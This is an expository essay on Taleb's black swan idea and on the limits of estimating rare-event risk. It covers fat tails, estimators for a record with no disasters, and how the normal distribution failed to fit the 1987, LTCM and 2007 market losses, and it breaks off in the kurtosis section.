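# Taleb's Black Swan and the Case for Imagining Unimaginable Catastrophes in Risk Planning

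## What Taleb means by a black swan

In finance and risk planning, a black swan is commonly an event that its observers did not expect, that has extreme consequences, and that looks predictable once it has happened. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former market trader, gave the term this meaning, mainly through his book *The Black Swan* (2007), which has sold more than three million copies according to MacTutor's *Prologue to The Black Swan*. Taleb argues that such events shape history and markets far more than ordinary events do, and that the usual tools of risk management hide them. Many readers have concluded that governments, banks and firms should make a habit of imagining catastrophes that seem absurd, but Taleb himself advises people to stop trying to predict black swans and to build things that survive them.

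Taleb gives a black swan three attributes in the book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*. It is an outlier, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. And people concoct explanations for it afterwards that make it seem predictable. Taleb's examples include the First World War, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet. Some black swans, like the internet, are good, and Taleb advises inventors and investors to expose themselves to as many of these as they can. An event that everyone expects can also be a black swan if it fails to happen.

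The third attribute, seeming predictable in hindsight, describes people more than events. In *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, a 2004 essay for Edge, Taleb attributes this hindsight bias to memory, which stores the past as a compressed story. The bias keeps people from learning how badly they were surprised, and they learn a lesson specific to the last event instead. After the First World War, the French built the Maginot Line along the route of the previous German invasion, and Hitler's army went around it.

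### The history of the phrase

The phrase dates back about nineteen centuries to *Satire 6*, a Roman tirade against marriage in which Juvenal called the perfect wife "a prodigy as rare upon the earth as a black swan". Europeans knew only white swans, so for centuries they used the phrase as a byword for the impossible. The South China Morning Post gives "an honest lawyer" as a typical use. In 1697 the Dutch navigator Willem de Vlamingh found black swans in Western Australia, which, as Low (2016) remarks in *Black swan*, showed how risky it is to declare something impossible.

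Philosophers took up the swan as an example in the problem of induction, the question of how far past cases justify a general rule. John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), pointed out that the belief that all swans are white was false even though the testimony of the known world had been unanimous. He argued that a lack of counterexamples supports a rule only if we have reason to think we would have come across any that existed. Karl Popper later used the swan to explain why nobody can prove a scientific theory. World Wide Words' *Black swan* recounts his argument that proving all swans are white would require checking every swan in existence, while a single black one is enough to refute the claim. Taleb, in a passage that Quotewise reproduces, credits the puzzle to David Hume. That attribution is questionable because, according to *How We Came to Think David Hume Wrote about Induction*,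 Hume considered himself an advocate of induction, and others saw him that way for about 150 years.

Taleb applied the idea of the black swan to financial markets in *Fooled by Randomness* (2001) and to history at large in 2007. Philosophers had used it to ask whether an exception is possible. A black bird harms no one, and Taleb observes that the first sighting can have interested only a few ornithologists. He uses the same logic to ask what happens when the exception is also the event that matters most. In a 2009 summary, which RealClearMarkets' *Nassim Nicholas Taleb on...Nassim Nicholas Taleb* (2009) quotes, he describes the problem as "the degradation of knowledge when it comes to rare events". The rarer the event, the less anyone knows about it, and in some fields those events determine the total.

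### A surprise for whom?

De Vlamingh's black swans surprised only Europeans. The bird is important to many Aboriginal people, as The Conversation notes, and they had never supposed that all swans were white. For Taleb, whether an event is a black swan depends on what the observer knows. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who carried them out. In the second edition, Taleb says the most severe mistake in reading the book is to look for an "objective" black swan, one that would be the same for every observer. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a technical monograph, he calls observer-dependence "a central property" and gives the example of a turkey's slaughter, which is a black swan for the turkey but routine for the butcher.

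Expectations can also change what happens. Taleb argues that if people had found the September 11 attacks reasonably conceivable on September 10, airlines would have fitted locked, bulletproof cockpit doors, fighter planes would have circled the towers, and the attack would not have taken place. He adds that something else might have happened instead, though he does not know what. He likewise argues that if people had expected the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, fewer would have lived on the exposed coasts and a warning system would have been in place. An important difference for planning is that foresight could have reduced the tsunami's harm but not stopped the wave, whereas the hijackers were looking for an attack their opponents did not expect and could have looked for another if that one had been blocked.

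### Thin tails and fat tails

The debate uses several terms from statistics. A probability distribution gives the chance of each possible value of a quantity, such as the height of a randomly chosen person or next year's flood losses. Its standard deviation, or sigma, measures how far values typically lie from the average. Its tails are the ends, which contain the extreme values. In the normal distribution, or bell curve, about 68 percent of values fall within one standard deviation of the average, and the chance of a larger deviation falls extremely fast as its size grows.

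Taleb divides the world into two imaginary countries. In Mediocristan, tails are thin, and no single case can change the total by much. In Extremistan, tails are fat, and one case can outweigh all the others combined. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) illustrates the difference with human weight and wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can have more wealth than the poorest two billion people combined.

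*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* uses two examples to distinguish thin-tailed from fat-tailed quantities. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, by far the most likely explanation is that both are about 2.05 metres tall, not that one is 4 metres and the other 10 centimetres. If two people picked at random have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

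In a normal distribution, an example of Mediocristan, the chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the average is 0.00135. The chance of doing so twice in a row is the square of that, about 1.8 in a million. The chance of a single deviation of more than six standard deviations is about one in a billion, or some 1,800 times smaller. So a very bad total comes from a long run of bad cases in Mediocristan, but from a single case in Extremistan. Ordinary insurance depends on the Mediocristan pattern, since an insurer survives by spreading many moderate losses over many customers. Taleb therefore concludes that nobody should write an uncapped insurance contract where a catastrophe is possible.

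In a fat-tailed distribution, most cases fall closer to the average than a bell curve would suggest, and the rare exceptions are far larger. When Taleb fattens the tails of a bell curve to imitate financial markets, the share of cases within one standard deviation of the average rises from 68 percent to somewhere between 75 and 95 percent. Fat tails therefore do not mean frequent disasters, though people often take them to. Because most days are calm and the rare departures are so large, a recent quiet period is a poor guide to danger.

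A black swan comes from incomplete knowledge, while fat tails determine how severe the consequences of that ignorance can be. Taleb calls large, very infrequent events that still fit the statistical model grey swans. Whether an event is grey or black depends on the observer, so the same market crash may be a grey swan to an analyst who works with fat-tailed distributions and a black swan to a colleague who relies on the bell curve.

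### Risk, uncertainty and the colours of swans

All of this arithmetic assumes that someone knows the distribution. The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and uncertainty, where they do not. Daniel Barth of the Federal Reserve Board and Stacey Schreft of the University of Maryland start from this distinction in *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (2025). They note that Knight implied but never stated that people facing uncertainty at least know which events are possible. They therefore add a further category, in which even the list of possible events is unknown, and reserve the name black swan for that.

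Their taxonomy sorts events by impact and by what people were aware of beforehand. Swans have large effects, while events with small or local effects are ducks, whatever anyone knew about them.

| Class | Awareness beforehand | Effect on existing models | Barth and Schreft's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| White swan | Known known: infrequent but well understood, with odds that people can estimate | Models hold | 1997 Asian financial crisis, Fukushima nuclear disaster |
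| Grey swan | Known unknown: people know it can happen but not how likely it is | Models survive with new parameters | 1987 stock market crash, Chernobyl |
| Black swan | Unknown unknown: outside human experience | Models turn out to be missing or wrong in critical ways | The first pandemic, the atomic bomb, September 11 |
| Duck | Any of the three | Little | Seasonal flu, the collapse of the investment firm Archegos |

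In this scheme, a type of event can change from black to grey to white as people learn about it. The first black swan of its kind shows people that such events are possible, which makes later ones grey. They become white as experts come to understand them through repetition. Bank runs went through this process, and governments responded with deposit insurance. The process can also reverse. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the runs that followed showed that online banking and uninsured deposits had changed how runs behave.

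Barth and Schreft object to Taleb's use of the word "rare". A rare event is one that seldom happens, like a 100-year storm, and we can call an event rare only if we have a probability distribution that already includes it. An event that nobody has conceived of is not in any distribution and so has no frequency. An event therefore cannot be both rare and outside all expectation. They think this confusion matters because officials who hear "rare" invest in better prediction, when hearing "unknowable" would lead them to look to resilience.

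The objection applies to "rarity", Taleb's shorthand for the first attribute, but less to the attribute itself, which concerns expectations. Later in the prologue, Taleb explains that by "improbable" he means improbable according to our current knowledge. On that reading, rarity is an observer's estimate, which may be very wrong, and the definition doesn't require a true frequency. Barth and Schreft come close to this position when they write that a black swan may have seemed rare only because the existing models were wrong.

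The deeper disagreement is about whose surprise counts. Barth and Schreft want to remove subjectivity from the concept, so they measure surprise against common wisdom. They therefore count September 11 as a black swan even though its planners had envisioned it. But this standard still depends on an observer, the public at large. It helps regulators, who need categories they can share with colleagues, but it fits some cases poorly. Barth and Schreft concede that experts had long warned of a global pandemic, yet they class COVID-19 as a black swan, while Taleb calls it a white one. Their tool for classifying events afterwards looks at government intervention, news coverage, international coordination, changes in business practice and new legislation. All five track how strongly people reacted, which is a doubtful guide to what they had known. They also class the 1993 bombing of the World Trade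 Center as a grey swan, eight years before the black swan at the same site, although in their scheme the black swan should come first.

Taleb's definition also makes it hard to check his claim that a small number of black swans explain almost everything in our world. If an event can be a black swan for one observer and not for another, someone must first specify whose expectations count. For a planner, however, the relative definition is probably more useful, because a bank can fail from something its own staff never considered, even if others in the profession had written papers about it.

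Everyday usage is looser than either definition. Marling and Williams (2026) say that black swans defy foresight, but their article is titled *2026 black swan watchlist for investors*. By the strict definitions, anything on such a list is at most a grey swan to someone who has read it. *Davies on Taleb* (2025), a set of notes on Dan Davies's newsletter, offers a more charitable view. On this view, black swans are mostly events that people could have predicted but did not because attention is finite, and a list of outlandish possibilities may at least direct some attention to them.

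Taleb can be quoted both for and against imagining black swans in risk planning. In 2004 he told readers of The New York Times that society should "reward people, not ridicule them, for thinking the impossible", and in the prologue to *The Black Swan* he complains that we lack imagination and repress it in others. Yet in *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, he insisted that nobody can measure black swan risks in any quantitative and predictive way. The difficulty comes from the definition of a black swan. Once a planner has imagined an event, it no longer lies wholly outside that planner's expectations, and the events that remain outside are the ones the planner missed.

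## Why past data cannot give the odds of unseen events

In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) uses the example of a turkey to argue that past records cannot give the odds of a black swan. People feed the turkey every day for 1,000 days, and each meal adds statistical weight to its conclusion that humans care about turkeys. On day 1,001, it is killed. Its confidence was highest the evening before, when its record was longest. A record of 2,000 meals would have made the turkey more confident without making its conclusion any more accurate.

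A friend of Taleb's reasoned the same way when he borrowed money to buy a package of subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit). The sales argument was that 30 years of history showed the trade was safe, and the friend thought this argument was irrefutable.

Neither record contained a disaster, and a record without one gives little information about how often disasters happen. The turkey also misunderstood why it was being fed, and more meals could not have corrected that.

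### Many distributions fit the same past

People observe events but not the probability distribution that produces them. They have to infer the distribution from the events, which Taleb calls the inverse problem. Many different distributions can fit the same observations closely, yet they may give very different probabilities for events outside the range of the data.

In a power law, a modest error in the tail exponent, alpha, can greatly change the odds of an extreme event. The chance of exceeding a size x falls in proportion to x to the power of minus alpha. If alpha is 2, a loss at least 100 times the smallest one the law covers has a chance of one in 10,000. If alpha is 3, the chance is one in a million. Analysts usually estimate alpha from the few largest observations, because only the far end of the data follows a power law. With ten such observations, the standard error is about a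 third of alpha, so an analyst who estimates 2.5 cannot rule out 2 or 3. Taleb made some 40,000 estimates of alpha from economic data and puts the average error above 1.

Taleb and Pilpel (2004) explain in *On the Unfortunate Problem of the Nonobservability of the Probability Distribution* that the inverse problem leads to a circular argument. Analysts must know the distribution to tell whether they have enough data, because estimating a bell curve takes few observations and estimating a distribution prone to extreme values takes many. But they can learn the distribution only from those same data.

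Taleb and Pilpel illustrate this with a person behind a veil who runs a hidden program and passes on only the numbers it produces. If the program rolls a die, observers soon learn what they need, because no roll can exceed 6. If it draws from a normal distribution, they still learn fairly fast, since the average and the spread determine everything else. If it draws from a normal distribution with occasional jumps, their estimates settle slowly, at a rate they do not know, and until the first jump they cannot distinguish this program from one without jumps. For some distributions with an alpha of 1 or less, the estimates never settle, because the distribution has no average.

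### The rarer the event, the more theory

In August 2007 a financial economist told The Wall Street Journal that markets had just gone through a string of events that should happen once in 10,000 years. Taleb points out that the economist could not have drawn this figure from personal experience, so it must have come from a model. He concludes that the rarer an event is, the less an estimate of its odds can rely on observation and the more it must rely on theory.

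Taleb suggests that measuring the frequency of an event that happens once every 1,000 days takes roughly 3,000 days of data, and that one that happens once every 5,000 days takes 15,000 or more. Even that much data gives an imprecise estimate. In 3,000 days, the once-in-1,000-days event happens three times on average, so the standard error of its estimated frequency is 58 percent of the frequency, and there is a 5 percent chance that it does not happen at all.

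The standard error of an observed frequency is the square root of p(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of the event in a year and T is the number of years on record. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on "physics envy" in finance, applies this to an event that happens once in 50 years. After 50 years of records, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, as large as the probability itself. Reducing it to a tenth of the probability would take about 4,900 years of records, even if the process stayed the same throughout.

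### Putting a number on the turkey's risk

If a statistician knows only that the turkey has had 1,000 days without a disaster, what odds of disaster should they give for day 1,001?

The observed frequency, 0 in 1,000, is clearly a bad estimate because it implies that the event is impossible. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) notes that an estimate of complete certainty would mean that finite experience had solved the problem of induction. In *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, a technical appendix, Taleb argues that anyone who estimates a probability must allow for some error in the estimate, so the probability cannot be exactly zero.

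This matters outside philosophy too, since companies often claim that a drug or component is safe because no failures have been reported. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the standard warning against this reasoning to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who wrote in 1983 that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

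Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids an estimate of zero by adding two imaginary days to a record of 1,000 days without a disaster, one with a disaster and one without. The estimated chance of a disaster becomes 1 in 1,002, or about 0.0010, a day. The Jeffreys version adds half a day of each kind and gives about 0.0005.

Taleb proposed an alternative on his website in *Maximum Ignorance Probability, with application to surgery's error rates* (2021). For each candidate probability p, he considers q, the chance of seeing no more disasters than the record contains. As p rises, q falls from near 1, where a clean record was almost guaranteed, to near 0, where a clean record would be a fluke. Taleb chooses the p at which q is exactly one half.

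He justifies choosing q = 1/2 by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which for an event with two possible outcomes equals −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). Its derivative is zero when log q = log(1 − q), so uncertainty is greatest at q = 1/2. When the record contains no disasters, q is the chance of n safe days in a row, (1 − p)^n, where p is the daily chance of disaster. Setting this equal to 1/2 gives a p of about 0.0007 for 1,000 days. For a surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death, the same method gives a death rate of about 1.1 percent.

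Replacing one half with 0.05 in the same equation gives a 95 percent upper bound on the turkey's daily risk, about 0.0030. If the risk were any higher, 1,000 safe days in a row would have had less than a 5 percent chance. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating how many records in a database match a description, uses 0.10 instead and gets 0.0023. It also shows that much higher rates are not credible, since at a rate of 1 percent, 1,000 draws would come up empty only about once in 23,000 attempts.

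| Method | Daily risk after 1,000 safe days |
|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 |
| Jeffreys | 0.0005 |
| Taleb's maximum ignorance estimator | 0.0007 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.0010 |
| 90 percent upper bound | 0.0023 |
| 95 percent upper bound | 0.0030 |

A textbook author who commented on Taleb's post doubted that data with no events can support a best estimate, and preferred to give reasonable bounds. Taleb replied that one could report a band by replacing the one half with one quarter and three quarters. For the turkey, this gives a band from about 0.0003 to 0.0014.

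Taleb (2026), in *Maximum Ignorance Probability and Rare Events*, shows that among estimators that never decrease as the number of observed events rises, this one is the smallest that underestimates the true probability no more than half the time. He also shows that, as the number of trials grows, the estimate approaches 0.69 divided by the number of trials if no events have occurred, and 1.68 divided by that number if one has.

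The 2026 paper also shows that the effect of a prior, the belief a Bayesian statistician holds before seeing the data, does not vanish if the record grows while the number of events stays the same. Bayesians usually expect a long record to make the choice of prior unimportant. But the estimates from Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys version differ by a factor of two after 1,000 safe days, and still do after a million.

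Taleb's estimator relies on an assumption, the choice of one half, although he presents it as needing no prior information. When the record contains no disasters, the estimate equals the median belief of a Bayesian who began with one imaginary disaster and no imaginary safe days. The estimate may also be too low half the time, which gives little protection to anyone a single disaster would ruin, so the 95 percent bound is more useful to a cautious planner.

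All of these figures assume that the odds are the same every day and that the days are independent. A surgeon's record may come close to meeting these assumptions, but the turkey's doesn't, because the farmer has already chosen a date for the slaughter. The risk was close to zero on each of the first 1,000 days and close to one on the next, so a risk of 0.0007 does not describe any day of the turkey's life. The meals are not evidence of safety either, since the farmer feeds the turkey in order to kill it. The turkey's record is closer to part of one observation, a single life that has not ended yet, than to 1,000 observations.

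The estimator, which Taleb considers especially suited to the black swan problem, helps with rare accidents whose odds stay steady. But no one can estimate the probability of slaughter without first thinking of it, just as no one could have forecast the wheel without inventing it.

### How slowly averages settle

Planners also need to know how large events are, and they often summarise sizes by an average. The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of a growing sample approaches the true average, if there is one, but not how fast. When observations are normally distributed, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the average of 30 observations has less than a fifth of the typical error of a single observation.

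*How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) uses a number called kappa to measure how quickly an average becomes reliable as observations accumulate. If M(n) is the typical deviation of the sum of n observations from its expected value, then M(n) = M(1) × n^(1/(2 − kappa)). For the normal distribution, kappa is 0 and the deviation grows with the square root of n. As kappa approaches 1, the deviation grows nearly in proportion to n, and averaging more observations brings almost no improvement.

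Taleb reports that matching 30 observations from a normal distribution takes 120 from a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails and an alpha of 3. It takes 543 from a Pareto distribution, a power law with a single tail, at the same alpha. For the "80/20" Pareto distribution, in which the top fifth of people hold four fifths of the wealth, his figure is more than a billion.

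These numbers are too high by the paper's own definition. Taleb defines the required sample as the smallest whose average has the same typical error as the average of the normal sample, after scaling the two distributions to equal spread. But he computes it with a shortcut, 30^(1/(1 − kappa)), that does not follow from this definition, and he uses the kappa for two observations, which is higher than the kappa for larger samples. Applying the definition directly gives about 44 observations for the Student t, 62 for the Pareto with an alpha of 3, and something over a million for the 80/20 Pareto.

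The exponent for the 80/20 case also varies. Taleb's 2018 paper uses about 1.14, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* uses 1.13, and the exact value is log 5 / log 4, or about 1.16. These small differences greatly change the required sample, which is a few million at 1.13 but a few hundred thousand at 1.16. No analyst could estimate the exponent to two decimal places from a realistic record of extreme events.

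How reliable an average is depends on how fat the tails are. With a tail exponent (alpha) of 3, which Taleb says is common in finance, an analyst needs perhaps one and a half to two times as much data as with thin tails, which is manageable. For something like wealth in an 80/20 society, hardly any realistic sample is large enough. Variance (the square of the standard deviation) is harder to estimate than the average. With an alpha of 3, its estimates settle far more slowly because their error depends on the fourth powers of the observations, which have no finite average.

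### A theorem about what the sample has missed

Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) prove a more general limit in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. The missing mass is the total probability of all outcomes that do not appear in a sample. If a collector has caught 1,000 butterflies, it is the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet in the collection.

The Good–Turing estimator is the classic way to estimate the chance that the next butterfly caught will belong to a new species. It divides the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of butterflies caught. If 30 species appear once among the 1,000 butterflies, the estimate is 3 percent. The turkey's record contains only one "species" of day, which appears 1,000 times, so the estimator again gives zero.

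Mossel and Ohannessian ask whether any method can estimate the probability of unseen events with a small relative error, say within 10 percent of the true value. Relative error is the measure that matters for catastrophes. Chances of one in 10,000 and one in a million differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but for the same catastrophe the expected loss differs a hundredfold.

One of their examples resembles the turkey's position. Imagine two worlds that differ only in the daily chance of an unusual outcome, which is one in a million in the first and one in 100 million in the second. In both worlds, a sample of 1,000 days will almost certainly contain only the usual outcome. Any method of estimating the chance from that sample must then give the same answer in both, and the answer will be badly wrong in at least one.

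In that example, the two worlds depend on the sample size. The main theorem covers the harder case, where the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows. Even then, for any estimator there is a distribution on which it keeps failing as the sample grows.

The proof starts from a distribution in which each outcome is half as likely as the one before. Mossel and Ohannessian split each outcome after the first into two new outcomes, giving one a quarter of the probability and the other three quarters, without revealing which gets which. Occasionally a sample contains every outcome up to the first member of some pair and nothing beyond it. The two possible orderings of that pair can produce exactly the same sample, even though one makes the missing mass 40 percent larger than the other does. For a given estimator, they choose the ordering that makes it fail at each stage, and so build a distribution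 on which it never becomes reliable.

The theorem has less bearing on practice than it may seem to. It guarantees only a relative error of more than 0.01 percent with a probability of more than 0.01 percent, though Mossel and Ohannessian did not seriously try to improve these constants. The two-worlds example is more worrying for a planner with a fixed amount of data.

Absolute error is much easier to control. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) shows that, for a region of outcomes chosen in advance, a version of Good–Turing has an error on the order of one divided by the square root of the sample size. For 1,000 days this is about 0.03, ten times the turkey's 95 percent bound, so the estimate is too imprecise to help here.

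Part of the theorem also appears to count against Taleb. Good–Turing does estimate the missing mass with a small relative error when the distribution has heavy tails, roughly those of a power law. Mossel and Ohannessian conclude that heavy tails make it possible to estimate the odds of rare events without restrictive assumptions. With heavy tails, new outcomes keep appearing, and the rate at which they appear is a good guide to how much is still missing, whereas with thin tails they become too rare to give much guidance.

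The two positions are compatible because the theorem concerns how likely an unseen outcome is, while Taleb worries mostly about how large it will be. If draws are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, the next one has exactly a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding all n earlier ones, whatever the distribution. An insurer can therefore know how often to expect record losses without knowing whether the next record will exceed the last by 5 percent or by a factor of 50.

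### The map of four quadrants

Taleb uses this difference between likelihood and size to map where statistics can be trusted. His map sorts decisions by their type of payoff and by the thickness of the probability distribution's tails. Some payoffs depend only on whether something is true, as in a bet on who wins a football match, while others depend on the size of the outcome, as in an investment.

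| | Thin tails | Fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes-or-no decisions** | First quadrant: statistics works very well, as with casino games and many laboratory experiments | Second quadrant: the problems are well known, but few real decisions are this simple |
| **Decisions that depend on size** | Third quadrant: statistical methods work surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: the domain of black swans, where models fail |

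The fourth quadrant is dangerous because extreme events there have no typical size. Taleb contrasts this with human lifespans, where the expected remaining years shrink with age. A woman in a rich country who reaches 79 can expect about ten more years, and one who reaches 90 can expect 4.7. With wars, the expected further deaths grow with the number already killed. By his figures, a war that has killed more than 5 million people should kill about 10 million, and one that has killed more than 500 million should kill about a billion. A power law with an alpha of 2 produces this pattern, since the average size of events beyond any threshold is then twice the threshold. Taleb says many people expected the First World War but nobody predicted its magnitude, so someone can correctly forecast a war and still know almost nothing about the damage it will do.

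To place a decision on the map, one has to know whether the distribution's tails are fat, and because of the inverse problem, the data may not be enough to tell. Taleb's answer is that a single extreme day can almost prove that the tails are fat, although no number of calm days can prove that they are thin.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* considers a six-sigma deviation, which has about a one-in-a-billion chance under the bell curve and a one-in-a-thousand chance under a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom. Even someone who gave the fat-tailed distribution odds of only 1 in 1,000 beforehand should therefore favour it by nearly 1,000 to 1 after seeing one such deviation. When nobody knows what the tails are like, Taleb assumes they are fat as a precaution, which he offers as a rule for making decisions rather than a discovery about the world. His advice for the fourth quadrant is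 mostly to leave it, for example by capping the possible loss.

### Impossible, or dependent on assumptions?

Taleb and Pilpel hold that a risk manager cannot assign a meaningful probability to a black swan, however much data there is, and can honestly say only that it might happen. The mathematics supports the weaker claim that data cannot supply the odds without an added assumption. Mossel and Ohannessian treat their theorem as a justification for making such assumptions. They show, for instance, that if each outcome is a fixed fraction as likely as the one before, an analyst can estimate that fraction from the sample and learn the missing mass.

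*WARNING* raises a related objection. Rare events are hard to analyse with purely statistical methods, but this is a limit of the methods, not necessarily a property of the events. Any one town usually goes centuries between total solar eclipses, yet astronomers can predict them to the minute from a theory of orbits, without counting past eclipses. The turkey's own record gave it no warning, but records of earlier flocks would have shown that turkeys tend to be killed in November.

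Some assumptions are easier to defend than others. Fire insurers can pool thousands of similar houses, and a contract that caps the loss makes the shape of the tail beyond the cap irrelevant. For a financial crisis, there are few comparable cases and no theory as good as the theory of orbits. Taleb and Pilpel add that some distributions change because people act on them, so a forecast can alter the odds it describes. I would not call estimation impossible in such cases, but the estimate is only as good as the model. Whether most risks that managers face are of this kind, as Taleb and Pilpel claim, is an empirical question that can't be settled with the turkey example or the theorem.

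Taleb's own later work is also in tension with the strong conclusion, since his estimator assigns a probability to an event that has never happened. The two are compatible only if that probability is conditional on the process being steady. Under that condition, a record with no events can put an upper limit on a risk. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses a rule by which 299 trials in a row without an event are enough to treat a risk as below 1 percent, at the 95 percent level. Smaller risks require many more trials. To show with the same confidence that its yearly chance of ruin was below 1 in 1,000, a bank would need about 3,000 years without a failure. Any such figure in a bank's risk report therefore comes almost entirely from a model.

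Past data leave much room for disagreement about the odds of nuclear war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If the odds were the same every year, Taleb's estimator would give a yearly risk of about 0.9 percent and Laplace's rule 1.2 percent, and the 95 percent upper bound would be 3.6 percent. The odds have surely not been the same every year, so even this range is too narrow. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) describes a talk by the engineer Alon Orlitsky about a published exchange on the probability of nuclear war in the following year. The exchange was between Martin Hellman, who helped invent public key cryptography, and Vinton Cerf, who designed some of the first internet protocols. According to Orlitsky, they could agree only that the risk was too high.

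## How the normal distribution fares against market and disaster records

When planners can get the odds of a disaster only from a model, the size of the disaster they expect depends on the model used. Finance has relied heavily on the normal distribution, partly because estimating it takes so little data. It can be checked against many market and disaster records, and the mismatch is clearest at the extremes.

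### What the bell curve rules out

If a stock index has a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, a 5-sigma fall is a one-day loss of 5 percent. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often a normal distribution produces falls of each size, assuming 250 trading days a year. The table compares their results with results for the fat-tailed Student t with an alpha of 3, scaled to the same standard deviation.

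| Daily fall of at least | Normal distribution | Power-law tails, alpha 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | Once in 3 years | Once in 7 months |
| 5 sigma | Once in 13,932 years | Once in 2.5 years |
| 10 sigma | Once in 5 × 10^20 years | Once in 19 years |
| 25 sigma | Once in 1.3 × 10^135 years | Once in 295 years |

Under the normal distribution, a 5-sigma fall happens about once in 3.5 million trading days. A 10-sigma fall is about 38 million billion times rarer, so the expected wait for one is billions of times the age of the universe. Under a power law with an alpha of 3, a fall twice as large is about eight times rarer, because 2 cubed is 8.

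The bell curve's probabilities also depend heavily on the estimate of sigma. If the index's true daily sigma is 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent, a 5 percent fall is a 4-sigma event, expected once in 126 years instead of once in 13,932. Taleb told a US House committee in 2011 that small errors in a model's inputs can understate the chance of a 12-sigma event by a factor of nearly a trillion. Under the bell curve, underestimating sigma by 21 percent is enough to produce an error that large.

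### The crashes of 1987, 1998 and 2007

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6 percent. *Critical Market Crashes* treats that day as the last of a four-day run in which the index lost 30.7 percent. If the standard deviation of daily returns is 1 percent, the one-day fall was a 22.6-sigma event. The normal distribution would not produce one in any imaginable length of time. The Student t distribution, which has power-law tails, would produce one about every 220 years, so one such day in the 130 years since the Dow began is unremarkable under that distribution. Some researchers, however, think that the largest crashes, which they call dragon-kings, come from a different process.

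Nine of the 14 largest unbroken declines in the Dow in the twentieth century lasted four days or more. A model that treats each day's price change as independent can estimate single-day falls correctly and still understate how much an investor loses over the whole decline.

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, made nearly 30 percent a year from 1994 to 1997. According to *Risk Budgeting*, the fund told investors that its standard deviation was $45 million a day and $206 million a month, on capital of $5 billion. The monthly figure is the daily one multiplied by the square root of 21, the number of trading days in a month, which is correct only if each day's gains and losses are independent of the other days'. The fund estimated from these figures that it would lose more than $105 million in a day, or $480 million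 in a month, only 1 percent of the time.

Long-Term Capital Management lost more than $4 billion between May and September 1998, much of it after Russia defaulted on its debt in August. By the fund's own figures, the loss was nearly ten standard deviations. At least two partners described it as a "10 sigma" event, according to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. If returns were normally distributed and the fund had estimated sigma correctly, a loss that large would be so improbable that no one should ever expect to see one. It is far more likely that the model was wrong. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, blamed the fund's reliance on recent history and the concentration of its bets.

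In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, explained heavy losses at one of the bank's hedge funds by "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years. Dowd and colleagues pointed out that the expected wait under a normal distribution is about 10^130 times longer, and that a single 25-sigma day is about as likely as winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. They concluded that the bankers were either extremely unlucky or incompetent.

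Dowd and colleagues dismissed the objection that real losses have fat tails, arguing that moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference to odds this small. But power-law tails with an alpha of 3 move it about 133 places, making a 25-sigma day a believable once-in-300-years event. Several such days in a row would still be absurdly unlikely if the days were independent, so the explanation must also involve clusters of large moves or a bad estimate of sigma.

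*WARNING* reports that a leveraged stock-trading strategy of the kind that failed that month lost about 25 percent in three days. Measured against the strategy's standard deviation in 2006, this was a 7-sigma event, with odds of about 1.3 in a trillion under the bell curve. A count of sigmas is a loss divided by an estimate of ordinary fluctuation, so a quiet year beforehand inflates it. The paper argues that a longer price history would not have helped much, because markets had changed. Viniar's figure of 25 sigmas probably reflects how Goldman measured sigma as much as what happened that August.

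### One day in forty years

Taleb's more systematic test uses kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. The calculation raises each deviation to the fourth power, so a single 10-sigma day counts as much as 10,000 one-sigma days. The normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. In 10,000 days of normally distributed returns, the largest day should supply about 0.6 percent of the sum of these fourth powers.

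In his Edge essay, Taleb wrote that a single day in the past 40 years accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the kurtosis in each of eight markets: oil, the S&P 500 index of US stocks, silver, UK interest rates, the Japanese Nikkei index, US deposit rates, sugar, and the dollar-yen exchange rate. The table in his 2009 paper *Errors, Robustness, and the Fourth Quadrant*, which he later attached to his testimony, supports this for only five of the eight.

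| Market | Share of kurtosis from the largest day | Years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 94% | 46 |
| S&P 500 | 79% | 56 |
| Crude oil | 79% | 26 |
| UK interest rates | 75% | 17 |
| Nikkei | 72% | 23 |
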